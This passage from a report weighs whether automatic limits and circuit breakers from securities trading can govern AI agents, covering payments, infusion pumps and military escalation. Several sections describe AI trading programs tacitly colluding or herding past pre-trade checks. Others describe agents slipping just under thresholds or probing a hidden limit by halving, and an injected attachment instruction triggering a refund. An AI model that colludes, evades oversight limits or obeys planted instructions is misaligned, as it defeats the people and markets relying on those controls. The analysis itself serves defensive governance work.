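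Rashie adds a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops the agent's code from reaching other files or networks. The paper concludes that an attacker who defeated the translation would still be trapped in the sandbox. That is reasonable for malicious code, but a malicious trade could still get out, because an approved order has to leave the sandbox to reach the exchange.

Rashie has published code and a demonstration but reports no trial of the system. The paper's speed figure, 5 microseconds per check, comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, which measured the time taken to evaluate an access request, a different task from finding and checking a proof about a trade. Rashie plans to start by running the system in "shadow mode", in which it checks trades after they happen and staff compare its results with the decisions of human compliance reviewers. That trial would measure how often the translation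 is wrong, and without that number, Rashie's promise of absolute compliance has no support.

Rashie's legal claim, that a fallible AI filter would fail the rule's test of "direct and exclusive control", is also too strong. That test concerns who may change the controls, and the rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", not infallible. Even with a perfect proof for the capital limit, the firm would still have to apply the rule's other checks and carry out its annual review.

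### Programs that learn to hold back

AI trading agents can cause harm even when no order is faulty. In a Wharton School simulation described by 凤凰网, AI programs that traded with one another without communicating could end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to each other's moves.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two programs know that a stock is worth more than its price. If both buy heavily, they push the price up quickly and share a small profit. Both earn more if they both hold back, because the price stays low for longer. The table gives one program's daily profit.

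| | Other program buys heavily | Other program holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Buys heavily** | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| **Holds back** | $500 | $1,500 |

On any single day, a program earns more by buying heavily, whatever the other program does. But suppose both have been holding back, and each responds to heavy buying by buying heavily itself from the next day on. Compared with holding back, a program that switches to heavy buying gains $500 on the first day and loses $500 on every later day, so by the third day it is worse off. A program that learns from its profits over thousands of rounds can settle into holding back, although nobody told it to cooperate and it never sent the other program a message.

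Other investors who sell the stock in the meantime receive too little for it. No pre-trade control would block this, because holding back produces smaller orders, which pass the size and exposure checks more easily. A tighter size limit could even help the programs by preventing either from buying heavily.

The simulation shows that this can happen, but it does not measure how often it would happen in a real market, where new competitors arrive and conditions change. It would also be hard to detect, because a single broker sees only its own customers' orders, and a pattern of restraint may look like ordinary caution. If the two programs belong to different firms, only an exchange or a regulator is likely to see both programs' orders.

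### Many agents and one signal

Herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once, requires even less coordination. Imagine 100 funds, each with an agent that sells $50 million of stock on one day in ten. On average they sell $500 million a day in total. How much the total varies depends on the correlation between the agents, ρ, which is 0 if they act independently and 1 if they always act alike:

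standard deviation = $50 million × √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 99ρ))

| Correlation between agents | Average daily sales | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $150 million |
| 0.2 | $500 million | $684 million |
| 1 | $500 million | $1.5 billion |

With a correlation of 1, the funds together sell $5 billion on one day in ten and nothing on the other nine. That is more than the $4.1 billion futures sale that preceded the 2010 flash crash, yet each fund stays within its $50 million limit. A broker could not prevent the combined sale by tightening one customer's limit.

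Whether language-model traders would herd like this depends partly on how closely they follow their instructions. Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market to study such questions (*Can Large Language Models Trade?*, 2025). Its order book allows partial fills and keeps unfilled orders from one round to the next, and its stock pays dividends. The agents differ in strategy, information and starting wealth, and they submit their decisions in a standard format with their reasoning in words.

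The language models followed their assigned strategies consistently, so agents built on the same model could still trade differently if firms assign them different strategies. The concern is that many firms may write similar instructions, which their agents would then carry out faithfully and at the same time.

Shared suppliers make similar behaviour more likely. In the UK survey, outside companies provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. 凤凰网 reports that only 24 percent of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and that 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. A faulty update from one supplier could affect many firms at once.

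*Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a joint experiment by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, an organisation owned by central banks), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers are building a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, and will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to learn how the models interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time.

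Fixed rules can cause herding too, as they may have done in the crash of October 1987, so existing protections may be enough if the language models herd no more than the simpler programs. The project's poster, BIS's *Project Logos*, says the project will also examine what amplifies correlated behaviour under stress and test ways to change that behaviour. The project began in June 2026 and has not published results.

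### The Bank of England and its doubters

In her June speech, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". She wants a person to remain responsible for the model, which doesn't require them to approve each of its orders. She also asked whether each firm uses its own models well and whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do. This second question is why the Bank is exploring market-wide halts for faulty AI.

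Human traders can use a trading halt to reconsider, but AI agents that run the same model on the same prices may reach the same conclusion when trading resumes. A halt for faulty AI would therefore have to last until somebody corrected or disconnected the models.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, raised similar concerns earlier. In 2024 he warned that a model trained only to maximise profit might learn to amplify a shock from outside the market, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024). An agent that profits from large price swings has a reason to make them larger, and it could do so with orders of normal size. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic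 AI Risk*.

By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of bids and offers that other traders depend on (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). That month, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but it wanted safeguards to grow with agents' authority (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The committee also noted that harm could arise even if every agent did what its owner intended.

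*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that many traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, but the survey supports it for the next year. The forecast depends on what firms will permit, though, and firms could change their minds faster than regulators can write rules. Breeden said that the present caution "could change quickly".

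Another reason to hold off is that the existing rules cover AI. FINRA describes its rules as technology-neutral, so a firm must supervise an AI tool as rigorously as any other system. In the EU, the same standard applies to trading by AI agents and by older programs. This argument is persuasive for an agent that sends too many orders, or orders that are too large or badly priced. The controls that would have stopped Knight's router would also stop a language model that made the same mistake.

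The argument for relying on the same checks is much less persuasive for collusion and herding, because the market access rule makes each broker responsible only for its own orders, and every broker may have complied even when agents collude or herd. The FCA is planning a framework for agents that covers identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Identity may be the most useful of these for trading, because the identifier on a US order shows which broker sent it but not which AI model produced it. A regulator who wanted to stop every agent running a faulty model would not know whose orders to block.

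## Judging whether another field can use such limits

Automatic limits suit trading partly because of what an order contains and where it has to go. In an AI output pipeline, other systems execute what an AI system produces without human review, and the outputs might be emails, loan decisions or military targets. Seven questions, drawn from the way limits work in markets, help to decide whether a limit could govern such a pipeline:

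1. Is the output in a small, fixed format?
2. Does the harm grow with something a program can measure?
3. Must every output pass through one point, run by whoever is liable for the harm?
4. Is there a reference value that the producer of the output does not set?
5. Is it safe to refuse or delay an output?
6. Can somebody afford or undo the errors that stay within the limit?
7. Does the producer adapt to the check?

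A yes is encouraging for every question except the last. Markets themselves don't pass all seven, because traders adapt to limits too.

### Format and meaning

An order has only a few fields, and for a simple purchase two of them, price and quantity, set the maximum loss. A customer who buys 2,000 shares at $2 can't lose more than $4,000.

Free text has no fields like the price and quantity of an order. A program can count an email's words and recipients, but a 40-word email to one person can give away a trade secret. Engineering designs have the same problem, since one wrong dimension can make a bridge unsafe without making the file any longer. A check that only counts things will miss these harms because they depend on what the content means.

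WhatsApp has tried a numerical limit on messages that its encryption prevents it from reading. Users could forward a message to at most five people or groups at once. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) tracked 784,000 different images in public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and tested the limit with a model of how diseases spread. In that test, the limit delayed false information considerably but could not stop highly viral content.

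A WhatsApp group could then have 256 members, so forwarding a rumour to five full groups reached up to 1,280 people. If one member of each group forwarded it to five new groups, the next round could reach up to 6,400 people and the one after that 32,000, without anyone breaking the limit. The limit also slowed true messages as much as false ones.

*Lawful but Awful* (2025), a study of laws on misinformation, compares slowing down false information to the circuit breakers on stock exchanges. Both impose a delay, but a trading halt gives buyers time to bid, whereas delaying a rumour helps only if somebody uses the time to correct it.

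One way around the problem is to split a task until each piece has a result that something like an automated test or a formal proof can verify, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends. This suits software better than prose, because a letter can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate.

### Measuring harm

A broker can measure most of its risks in dollars, but military escalation has no comparable unit. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, acknowledges this difficulty in proposing circuit breakers for the battlefield. If fighting escalated too quickly, AI systems on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. The trigger would be an "escalation metric" that might combine the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons.

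Military actions are hard to weigh against each other. A single missile aimed at a nuclear command centre could be far more dangerous than 10,000 soldiers moving along a border, yet it would barely change the count of combatants. A limit based on such a poor measure would stop large but harmless actions and let small, dangerous ones through.

Businesses often measure whatever is easiest. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes circuit breakers that monitor how often an agent sends requests or how much it spends on tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. These would catch an agent stuck in a loop, as Knight Capital's router was, but not one that deletes a customer database with one short command.

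### A single gate

In US markets, the broker-dealer both controls which orders reach the market and is liable for them, and war has no equivalent party. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that the exchange, not the traders, halts trading, and that no such central authority controls both sides of a battle. The proposal to use circuit breakers in war relies on arms treaties to put them in every country's AI systems. A country that suspected its enemy of disabling its breaker would have a strong reason to disable its own.

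Some AI agents also have no checkpoint where limits can be enforced. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), no intermediary can monitor an agent that runs on its user's own computer. Such an agent can skip a company's checks, much as traders with naked access could skip their broker's.

A gate without liability isn't enough, because an operator that doesn't pay for the harm has little reason to keep its limits tight.

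### An independent reference

A price check compares an order with a quote that comes mostly from other traders. The simulated exchange in *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) has assets with and without this protection. The prices of Bitcoin and two other cryptocurrencies come from an outside feed, which the agents' orders can't move. But the agents can also create their own tokens, whose prices depend on the agents' own trades.

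Suppose two cooperating agents trade a new token back and forth, each time at 10 percent above the last price. Eight trades take it from $1 to $2.14. A check that allows orders within 10 percent of the last trade would pass all eight, because the agents' own trades set the reference price.

Where there is no price, past behaviour may serve as the reference. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) simulated a group of agents whose decisions gradually drifted towards a forbidden action. One monitor compared the mix of decisions with the expected mix, and another counted only forbidden actions. The first gave a median of 65 steps' warning before the violation, and the second gave 12.

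The researchers, who work at Santander bank's AI lab, built the simulation so that the drift appeared first among harmless decisions, which favoured the first monitor. They also kept the expected mix fixed during each test. This matters in practice because an expected mix that a firm keeps updating from its agents' recent decisions will drift along with them.

### Wrong refusals and undetected errors

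If a broker's check wrongly rejects an order, the customer may miss a good price but can usually try again. A military unit whose defences pause under attack may not get another chance. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law accepts that its circuit breaker could cause short-term defeats in return for keeping a skirmish from becoming a war, but commanders may not accept that trade-off. When blocking an action is dangerous, people tend to set limits so loose they rarely trigger, or find a way to switch them off.

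Errors within the limit also have to be tolerable. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. If a limit caps the cost of each error at $50, the ten errors cost at most $500 a day, which many firms could afford. If the agent instead controls warehouse robots and each error can break someone's hand, a limit of one injury per action is inadequate because it still allows up to ten injuries a day.

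Robinhood, a retail broker, confines a customer's AI agent to a separate account. LexBlog's *agents at the gate ai agentic trading and the regulatory frontier* (2026) explains that the agent can use only the money the customer puts there, though the customer remains responsible for its trades.

Some fields can undo errors instead of relying on limits to prevent them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that banks can void fraudulent transactions and social media companies can take down posts, but nobody can reverse a physical injury. It also warns of moral hazard, because developers and users have less reason to prevent mistakes that are easy to undo. Charging them an insurance premium or part of the cost would restore some of that incentive.

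Few AI agents have a way to roll back changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### Producers that learn the limit

A size limit can stop a trader who types an extra zero by mistake, but some traders try to get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. On a battlefield, an aggressor could likewise advance in steps too small to trigger the breaker, which would then restrain only the defender.

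Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, expect advanced AI agents to evade limits in the same way, for instance by slowing a burst of transactions to stay just below a threshold. They propose varying the triggers and keeping them secret, as auditors do with some of their tests.

Keeping a limit secret won't work for long on its own if an agent learns whether each attempt passed. The agent can find a limit between 1 and 1,000 in about ten attempts by halving the range each time. The operator would have to change the limit regularly or treat repeated rejections as a warning. Honest users would also find it harder to plan around a limit they can't see.

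### Circuit breakers for an economy of AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have published one of the fuller proposals for applying circuit breakers to AI. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from many specialised agents working together instead of from a single powerful model. One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, so that the group can do work no member could do alone.

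They want such agents to deal with one another inside a virtual market with controlled connections to the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, used the 2010 flash crash as a warning that if agents negotiate faster than people can react, a collapse in their market could spread to the real economy.

The circuit breakers would monitor volatility and other signs of risk to the whole market, including:

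- a rapid increase in transactions between agents
- one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources
- the rate at which agents create new tools.

When one of these measures passes its threshold, the system responds automatically. The mildest responses raise the cost of each transaction or limit how many requests a fast agent can send, and affect particular agents or parts of the market. The most severe response pauses all non-essential agent activity.

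A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis. Full operation can resume once the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, brought under control. The paper doesn't specify who makes that decision. Elsewhere it calls for certified human overseers with the power to intervene, and for procedures for resuming safely if a stop proves unwarranted.

This is stricter and better suited to faulty software than a stock exchange's halt, which usually ends after a few minutes whether or not anyone has found the cause. But some anomalies take days to explain, and businesses that depend on the agents would press to have these anomalies quickly classified as harmless. Unless a named person is responsible for the restart, it is unclear who would resist that pressure.

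The measures also indicate harm less directly than a stock price indicates a loss. Transactions between agents could surge because of a runaway loop or because of holiday shopping. The paper proposes no numerical thresholds. It also doesn't define "non-essential", so someone would have to decide in advance whether an agent that orders hospital supplies may continue during a pause.

The proposal better meets the need for a single gate, because every agent would need a registered identity linked to a legal owner before it could enter the market. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that this concentrates power, since anyone who took control of the central systems could disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons.

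Nobody has tested the whole design. The closest evidence comes from simulated trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that combining hard limits outside the model with a fast way to respond removed the crashes that 400 AI agents had caused or amplified.

### Controls before failure

In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the blogger meelod argues that finance, and above all Knight, shows why fast, automated systems need working controls before anything fails. Meelod finds this lesson more useful than the circuit breaker itself, and thinks AI doesn't need a literal one.

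For an AI agent, this means separating what it may propose, what it may prepare, what it may do with approval and what it may never do. A purchasing agent might compare suppliers freely but have no power to sign a contract or release a payment. Such boundaries tend to erode as people connect a database, then later automate the final click to save time. Each change looks reasonable, but together they can give the agent powers that nobody decided to grant.

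meelod also identifies three weaknesses in the comparison with finance. A trading program does a few kinds of thing, whereas an agent may write code, send messages and spend money, so there is no single equivalent of a position limit. It is easy to establish what a trading program bought, but an agent can use its tools correctly in pursuit of the wrong goal. And an agent's behaviour can change after its approval, when a supplier updates the model. Depending on the system, the right control may be a spending cap, a way to undo changes, or a decision not to use the agent at all.

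This is good advice, and Knight's case supports it, but it applies to almost any technology. A hospital or a law firm can decide who owns its limits, but it still has to find out whether a limit would catch the errors it fears.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

The most serious objection to limits on individual outputs is that harm can come from a combination of outputs that are each acceptable. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the company. The agent has permission to do each, but the two actions together may leak data.

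One proposed approach is to judge each action in light of everything the agent has done so far. A policy takes the agent's identity, its earlier steps, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and estimates the probability of a violation. For example, an email would pass if the agent had read only public data, but fail if the agent had already opened a confidential database.

A broker's credit threshold also accounts for earlier orders, but checking it requires only addition, and it catches any combination of orders that costs too much. The email policy catches only the combinations that someone has thought of. Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework and report no experiments.

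Where an instruction came from can matter as much as an agent's history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that received an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. The instruction came from an attachment, not from the official in charge, but the agent received it in a summary and could not tell. A limit of 10,000 rupees would have let the refund through. The book proposes labelling each instruction with its source and keeping that label through every summary.

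The loan example from de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because every decision follows the rules. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy on average, but one has thin credit files, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness are less certain. A cautious lender marks down uncertain estimates:

score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

The table uses the simulation's uncertainties, 0.30 for applicants with full files and 0.65 for those with thin ones. Both applicants have an estimate of 0.50, and the pass mark of 0.30 is invented.

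| Caution | Full file | Thin file | Who gets a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.305 | Both |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.11 | Full file only |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.15 | Neither |

The check requires each lending program to treat applicants alike if they have the same final score. Every program passes, even when equally creditworthy applicants get different decisions.

In the simulation, 200 such programs became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points without any violation of the check. The researchers then added a limit on the gap itself. When the gap passed 5 points, the system reduced the authority of some programs and corrected the others. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

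So an aggregate limit can work here too, if it measures the right thing. The main fault seems to have been checking consistency instead of outcomes, rather than the number of programs, because a single program with the same formula could also produce a gap.

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues set three conditions for such a limit: all important actions must pass through the control, the harm must be measurable across the whole group, and the response must come before serious damage. Their simulation met these conditions easily because the control could see the exact gap at once. A real bank may have unreliable data on who belongs to which group, and may not learn of a problem for months. The simulated programs were also simple formulas, not language models.

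### Harm without a common unit

A trading firm can add a loss on one stock to a loss on another, but a public agency can't easily add ten wrongly refused benefit claims to one leaked medical record. If the agency combines both kinds of error in a single score, a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other.

The best reply is to keep the limits separate. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend that a low risk in one area should never offset access to payments, an effect on regulated customers, a security risk or the ability to take irreversible actions. This works for harms that a program can count, but they concede that it doesn't work for harms that are hard to measure statistically, such as a loss of dignity.

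meelod accepts that a biased hiring system or a misleading medical summary may have no "price band" to trigger, and replies that finance offers questions to ask rather than a template to copy. That rescues the comparison but not the limit, since the hiring system would still need someone to examine its decisions.

### Fields without a gatekeeper

The lack of a liable gatekeeper is easier to fix, because governments can create one. Markets had no such gatekeeper either until US law and the SEC's market access rule gave broker-dealers that role.

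Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) suggests using payment networks to control AI agents, because the networks are centralised enough to cut off an agent that misbehaves. That would restrain an agent that needs to spend money but not one that spreads slander for free.

War remains the hardest case. CNAS (2018), a US security think tank, warned that battlefields lack the fail-safes markets have, and no government can impose them on its enemies.

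### Replacing the reviewer or capping the damage

Institutions often approve rules instead of individual actions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) applies this practice to AI agents with a "delegation envelope." The agent acts freely inside the envelope and asks at its edge. Outside it, the agent refers the matter to someone else or does nothing. The more serious an action is, the more certain the system must be that the action falls inside the envelope. An agent might need 90 percent certainty to reschedule a meeting and 99.9 percent to cancel a contract.

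Under this arrangement, the reviewer's judgement moves into rules that people write before the agent acts. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a governing body records that judgement in a table of thresholds and keeps every version of the table. The table can replace a reviewer only if it captures the reasons a reviewer would have had for refusing an action.

*Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) used a model of Facebook posts to test a "virality circuit breaker", which stopped a post after a fixed number of engagements, such as likes and shares, until a moderator approved it. A limit of 100 led to a lasting fall in engagement with anti-vaccine posts, but limits of 500 and 1,000 did not. None of the three limits was both effective and practical, because the researchers concluded that reviewing every post that reached 100 engagements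 would be too much work.

Before an organisation removes its reviewers, it can test whether a limit would replace them by running both on the same outputs and comparing which ones they stop. Suppose reviewers refuse 20 of 1,000 outputs. If the limit blocks 19 of those 20 and few others, it could nearly replace the reviewers for that task. If it blocks only five, the other 15 will take effect once the reviewers have gone, and the limit will only cap the loss from each. With a cap of $200, the losses total at most $3,000, which a firm might accept to save the reviewers' time. If each of the 15 discloses a patient's medical records, the firm still needs the reviewers.

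## Applying such limits to payments, drug infusion and DNA orders

A payment by an AI agent looks much like a securities order, with an amount, a recipient and little else for a program to check, so trading limits carry over to payments fairly easily. A program can also check a drug infusion against a numerical limit, but a patient may need the dose that the limit blocks. Synthetic DNA orders are the hardest case, because neither the length nor the price of an order indicates how dangerous it is.

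### What an agent may spend

Someone might ask an agent to buy running shoes for under $120 when they come back into stock, then be asleep when they do. The agent needs permission in advance, and whoever releases the money needs evidence of it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides that evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may do.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to pay. A user who is present sees the final purchase and approves it, which is ordinary human review. A user who won't be present signs an "open" mandate containing limits. Once the agent has found the item, it enters the exact amount and the shop's name in a "closed" mandate, signs that with its own key and submits both mandates. The company that holds the user's payment details compares them before it releases a credential for the payment, and the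 card network may also compare them. The shop makes a similar comparison for the goods.

These comparisons must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, even if the company uses a language model for other work. The agent can't raise its own limit, since changing $120 to $1,200 would invalidate the user's signature. But the agent drafts the open mandate, so if it misreads the request and enters $1,200, only the user can catch the error, by reading the screen before signing.

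AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits that a user can sign. Most have a rough counterpart among a broker-dealer's controls.

| Limit | What it restricts | Closest trading control |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of each payment | Limit on order size |
| Allowed payees | Who can receive money | List of restricted securities |
| Recurrence | How often the agent can pay, and how many times | Limit on repeated orders |
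| Budget | The total of all payments | Credit threshold |

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, another standard for agents' purchases, uses a narrower permission. Agentic Commerce's *Delegate payment* describes a token that replaces the card number and works for one merchant, one checkout and one maximum amount, until it expires. The protocol currently supports only single-use tokens, so no token needs a running total. But an agent that obtains forty $50 tokens can spend $2,000, so a system outside the tokens has to track the combined spending.

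The payments industry is trying to agree on common rules. Mastercard launched Verifiable Intent in March 2026 to link a consumer's identity, instructions and purchase in one tamper-resistant record, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports. Google and Mastercard have since contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, as a starting point for shared specifications.

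### A monthly budget in numbers

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The consumer could also cap each payment at $100.

| Purchase | Amount | Running total | $100 cap per payment | $300 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $70 | $70 | Pass | Pass |
| Second | $85 | $155 | Pass | Pass |
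| Third | $90 | $245 | Pass | Pass |
| Fourth | $75 | $320 | Pass | **Reject** |

The fourth purchase is an ordinary grocery bill, and only the running total reveals the problem.

The difference is larger when an agent makes many small payments. Suppose a fault makes it buy the same $4 carton of milk repeatedly. The $100 cap never blocks a purchase, and 1,000 cartons cost $4,000. The budget stops the agent after 75 cartons, when it has spent $300. A limit on the number of purchases can stop it sooner. With a limit of eight, the agent would have spent $32.

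A monthly budget of $300 is awkward to set in AP2. AP2's budget covers everything the agent spends under a mandate and has no monthly reset, so a $3,600 budget for the year would let the agent spend all of it in January. Adding a monthly recurrence limit doesn't help a household that shops every week, because it allows only one payment a month. Weekly payments of up to $75 come closer, but a month can contain five of them, for a total of $375.

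The simplest solution is a separate $300 mandate for each month, valid only between set dates. Even then, the agent could spend $300 on 31 January and another $300 the next day.

### Who keeps the total

A budget works only if somebody records every payment. AP2 requires whoever checks a payment to add the amount to the total, but an agent may be able to pay through more than one company. If a card provider and a bank keep separate records of the same $300 budget, the agent can spend $600.

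AP2 forbids an agent to submit another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. This rule is meant to stop the agent from using one permission for several purchases at once. However, it depends on the agent's cooperation, and AP2's security model treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies that check the payments need a way to enforce the rule.

EMVCo (2026), which manages technical specifications for card payments, proposed a remedy in September. Its draft framework would create "Intent Services", a shared record of what the consumer has authorised, which payment companies could consult before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo may also develop a marker to identify payments made by agents. PYMNTS notes that nobody has to adopt any of this yet. A shared record would also have the same drawback as a shared credit threshold in trading, because every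 payment would depend on one system.

The total should include payments that the agent has scheduled but not yet sent, for the same reason that a broker-dealer counts open orders. Dakota, a payments company, does this. If an agent has spent $200 of a $300 budget and scheduled an $80 bill for later in the month, it has $20 left to spend, not $100.

Dakota also requires an overall spending ceiling before a user can add a payee. Without one, a user who had given an agent $100 for each of three shops could add a fourth and raise the possible total from $300 to $400, although no amount in the mandate had changed.

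### Cutting off an agent's money

Limits in a mandate protect the user who signed it. A Bank Underground article by Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, proposes using the payment system to protect everyone else. Denton suggests requiring owners to register any wallet an agent controls, restricting what the wallet can pay for or how much it can spend, and referring unusual payments to someone for a decision. In an emergency, the authorities could cut agents off under powers agreed in advance. People's own accounts would keep working as they do now.

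These are Denton's views and not the Bank's. Banks and card networks already monitor and block payments to enforce sanctions and money laundering laws, so much of what the restrictions would need is in place. The restrictions would be easy to lift if agents turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

A spending cap on agents would be hard to enforce because agents can be hard to identify. An agent that uses its owner's card number may look just like the owner, and an owner who wants to avoid the cap has little reason to register the agent. The cap would also have to apply to each owner rather than each wallet. Otherwise, someone with 20 wallets, each capped at $500, could let agents spend $10,000.

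Denton acknowledges that agents could use cryptocurrency to avoid banks, but points out that most suppliers and workers still want ordinary money, so an agent would usually have to convert its cryptocurrency through a firm that regulators can reach. This argument is persuasive for now. The claim that an AI system can't act at a meaningful scale without financial access is less convincing, because an agent can break into computers or copy software without buying anything.

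A spending cap limits the cost of ordinary mistakes but may do little to prevent them, as Denton's example of a badly behaved agent shows. A *Washington Post* journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking for confirmation. A $50 cap would have allowed the purchase, and a cap low enough to block it would have blocked most grocery orders too.

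Numerical limits suit agents' payments well if the main danger is losing money and somebody keeps a reliable total. The biggest gap is liability. Breeden lists consent to multiple transactions, dispute handling and responsibility for erroneous payments among the issues regulators and the industry still have to settle. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt. Signed mandates will help in disputes by recording what the user agreed to, but until the rules determine who bears the losses, no company has a broker-dealer's incentive to keep the limits tight.

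### Dose limits in infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A "smart" pump also contains a drug library, a table of acceptable settings for each drug and hospital department. When a nurse programs the pump, its software compares the dose with the library. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors*, the protocol for the ECLIPSE study, describes both hard and soft limits. A broker-dealer's blocks can also be hard or soft.

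Suppose patients normally receive 4 to 10 milligrams of a drug per hour, and the hospital sets a soft limit at 12 and a hard limit at 30. A nurse who types 100 instead of 10 can't start the infusion. A nurse who types 20 gets a warning but can override it, so a patient who needs 15 can still receive it. But if the doctor ordered 5 and the nurse types 8, the pump gives no warning, because 8 is a normal dose for other patients.

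A limit also has to account for the patient's size. If a drug's dose depends on weight, a baby of 3.5 kilograms needs 3.5 times as much as a baby of 1 kilogram. A fixed limit that suits the larger baby would allow a large overdose for the smaller one. A limit per kilogram prevents this, as long as the nurse enters the right weight.

*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how researchers tested limits for a neonatal intensive care unit before using them. They started with 601 medication errors that staff had reported over two years. Only 21 involved a wrong infusion rate, but those reports showed how such mistakes happen. They then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies of 1 and 3.5 kilograms, using 226 test cases that included rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high and mix-ups between drugs.

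Broker-dealers could copy this method. At Merrill Lynch, tests with realistic mistakes would have shown that the limits were far too high.

### How many errors the pumps prevent

Estimates of the benefit of smart pumps vary widely. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review of research up to 2019, cites one study in which infusion errors fell by 80 percent. It also describes a two-year study in an adult intensive care unit, in which Larsen and colleagues credited the pumps with preventing 1,136 errors, 74 of them among the most severe.

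Husch and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they examined infusions throughout a hospital that used ordinary pumps. They found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. According to the ECLIPSE protocol, they estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

Both results can be right, because a count of prevented errors leaves out mistakes that never triggered a limit, whereas Husch and colleagues looked for errors of every kind. A stand-alone pump has no record of the prescription, so it can't detect that a normal dose is of the wrong drug or meant for another patient. Hospitals can connect pumps to electronic prescriptions and barcode scanners so that the software can compare the dose with the patient's prescription.

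Nurses can also bypass the drug library. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* describes a neonatal unit where staff gave 11 to 16 percent of infusions without the library's protection. Staff told the researchers that the library lacked many of the fluids they used. In response, the hospital worked on expanding the library, which was probably more useful than telling nurses to follow the rules.

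Pumps record how often nurses override warnings, but the override rate alone is hard to interpret. Suppose a pump gives 1,000 warnings, and nurses override 950, or 95 percent, and correct the dose after the other 50. If 940 of the overridden doses were right for the patient, the warnings caught 50 of 60 mistakes and included 940 false alarms. If only 700 were right, the override rate would be the same, but nurses would have dismissed 250 real warnings.

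A limit can also prevent many errors without preventing much harm. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps* cites observational studies in which up to about 60 percent of infusions involved an error, and recent studies in which at most 1.1 percent of the discrepancies and errors were potentially harmful. A hospital should therefore judge a limit mainly by how well it stops the few serious overdoses.

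### Insulin without review of each dose

A nurse still chooses the dose on a smart pump. Automated insulin delivery removes that step for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and a program adjusts the pump in response. The program can make 288 dosing decisions a day, too many for a doctor to review.

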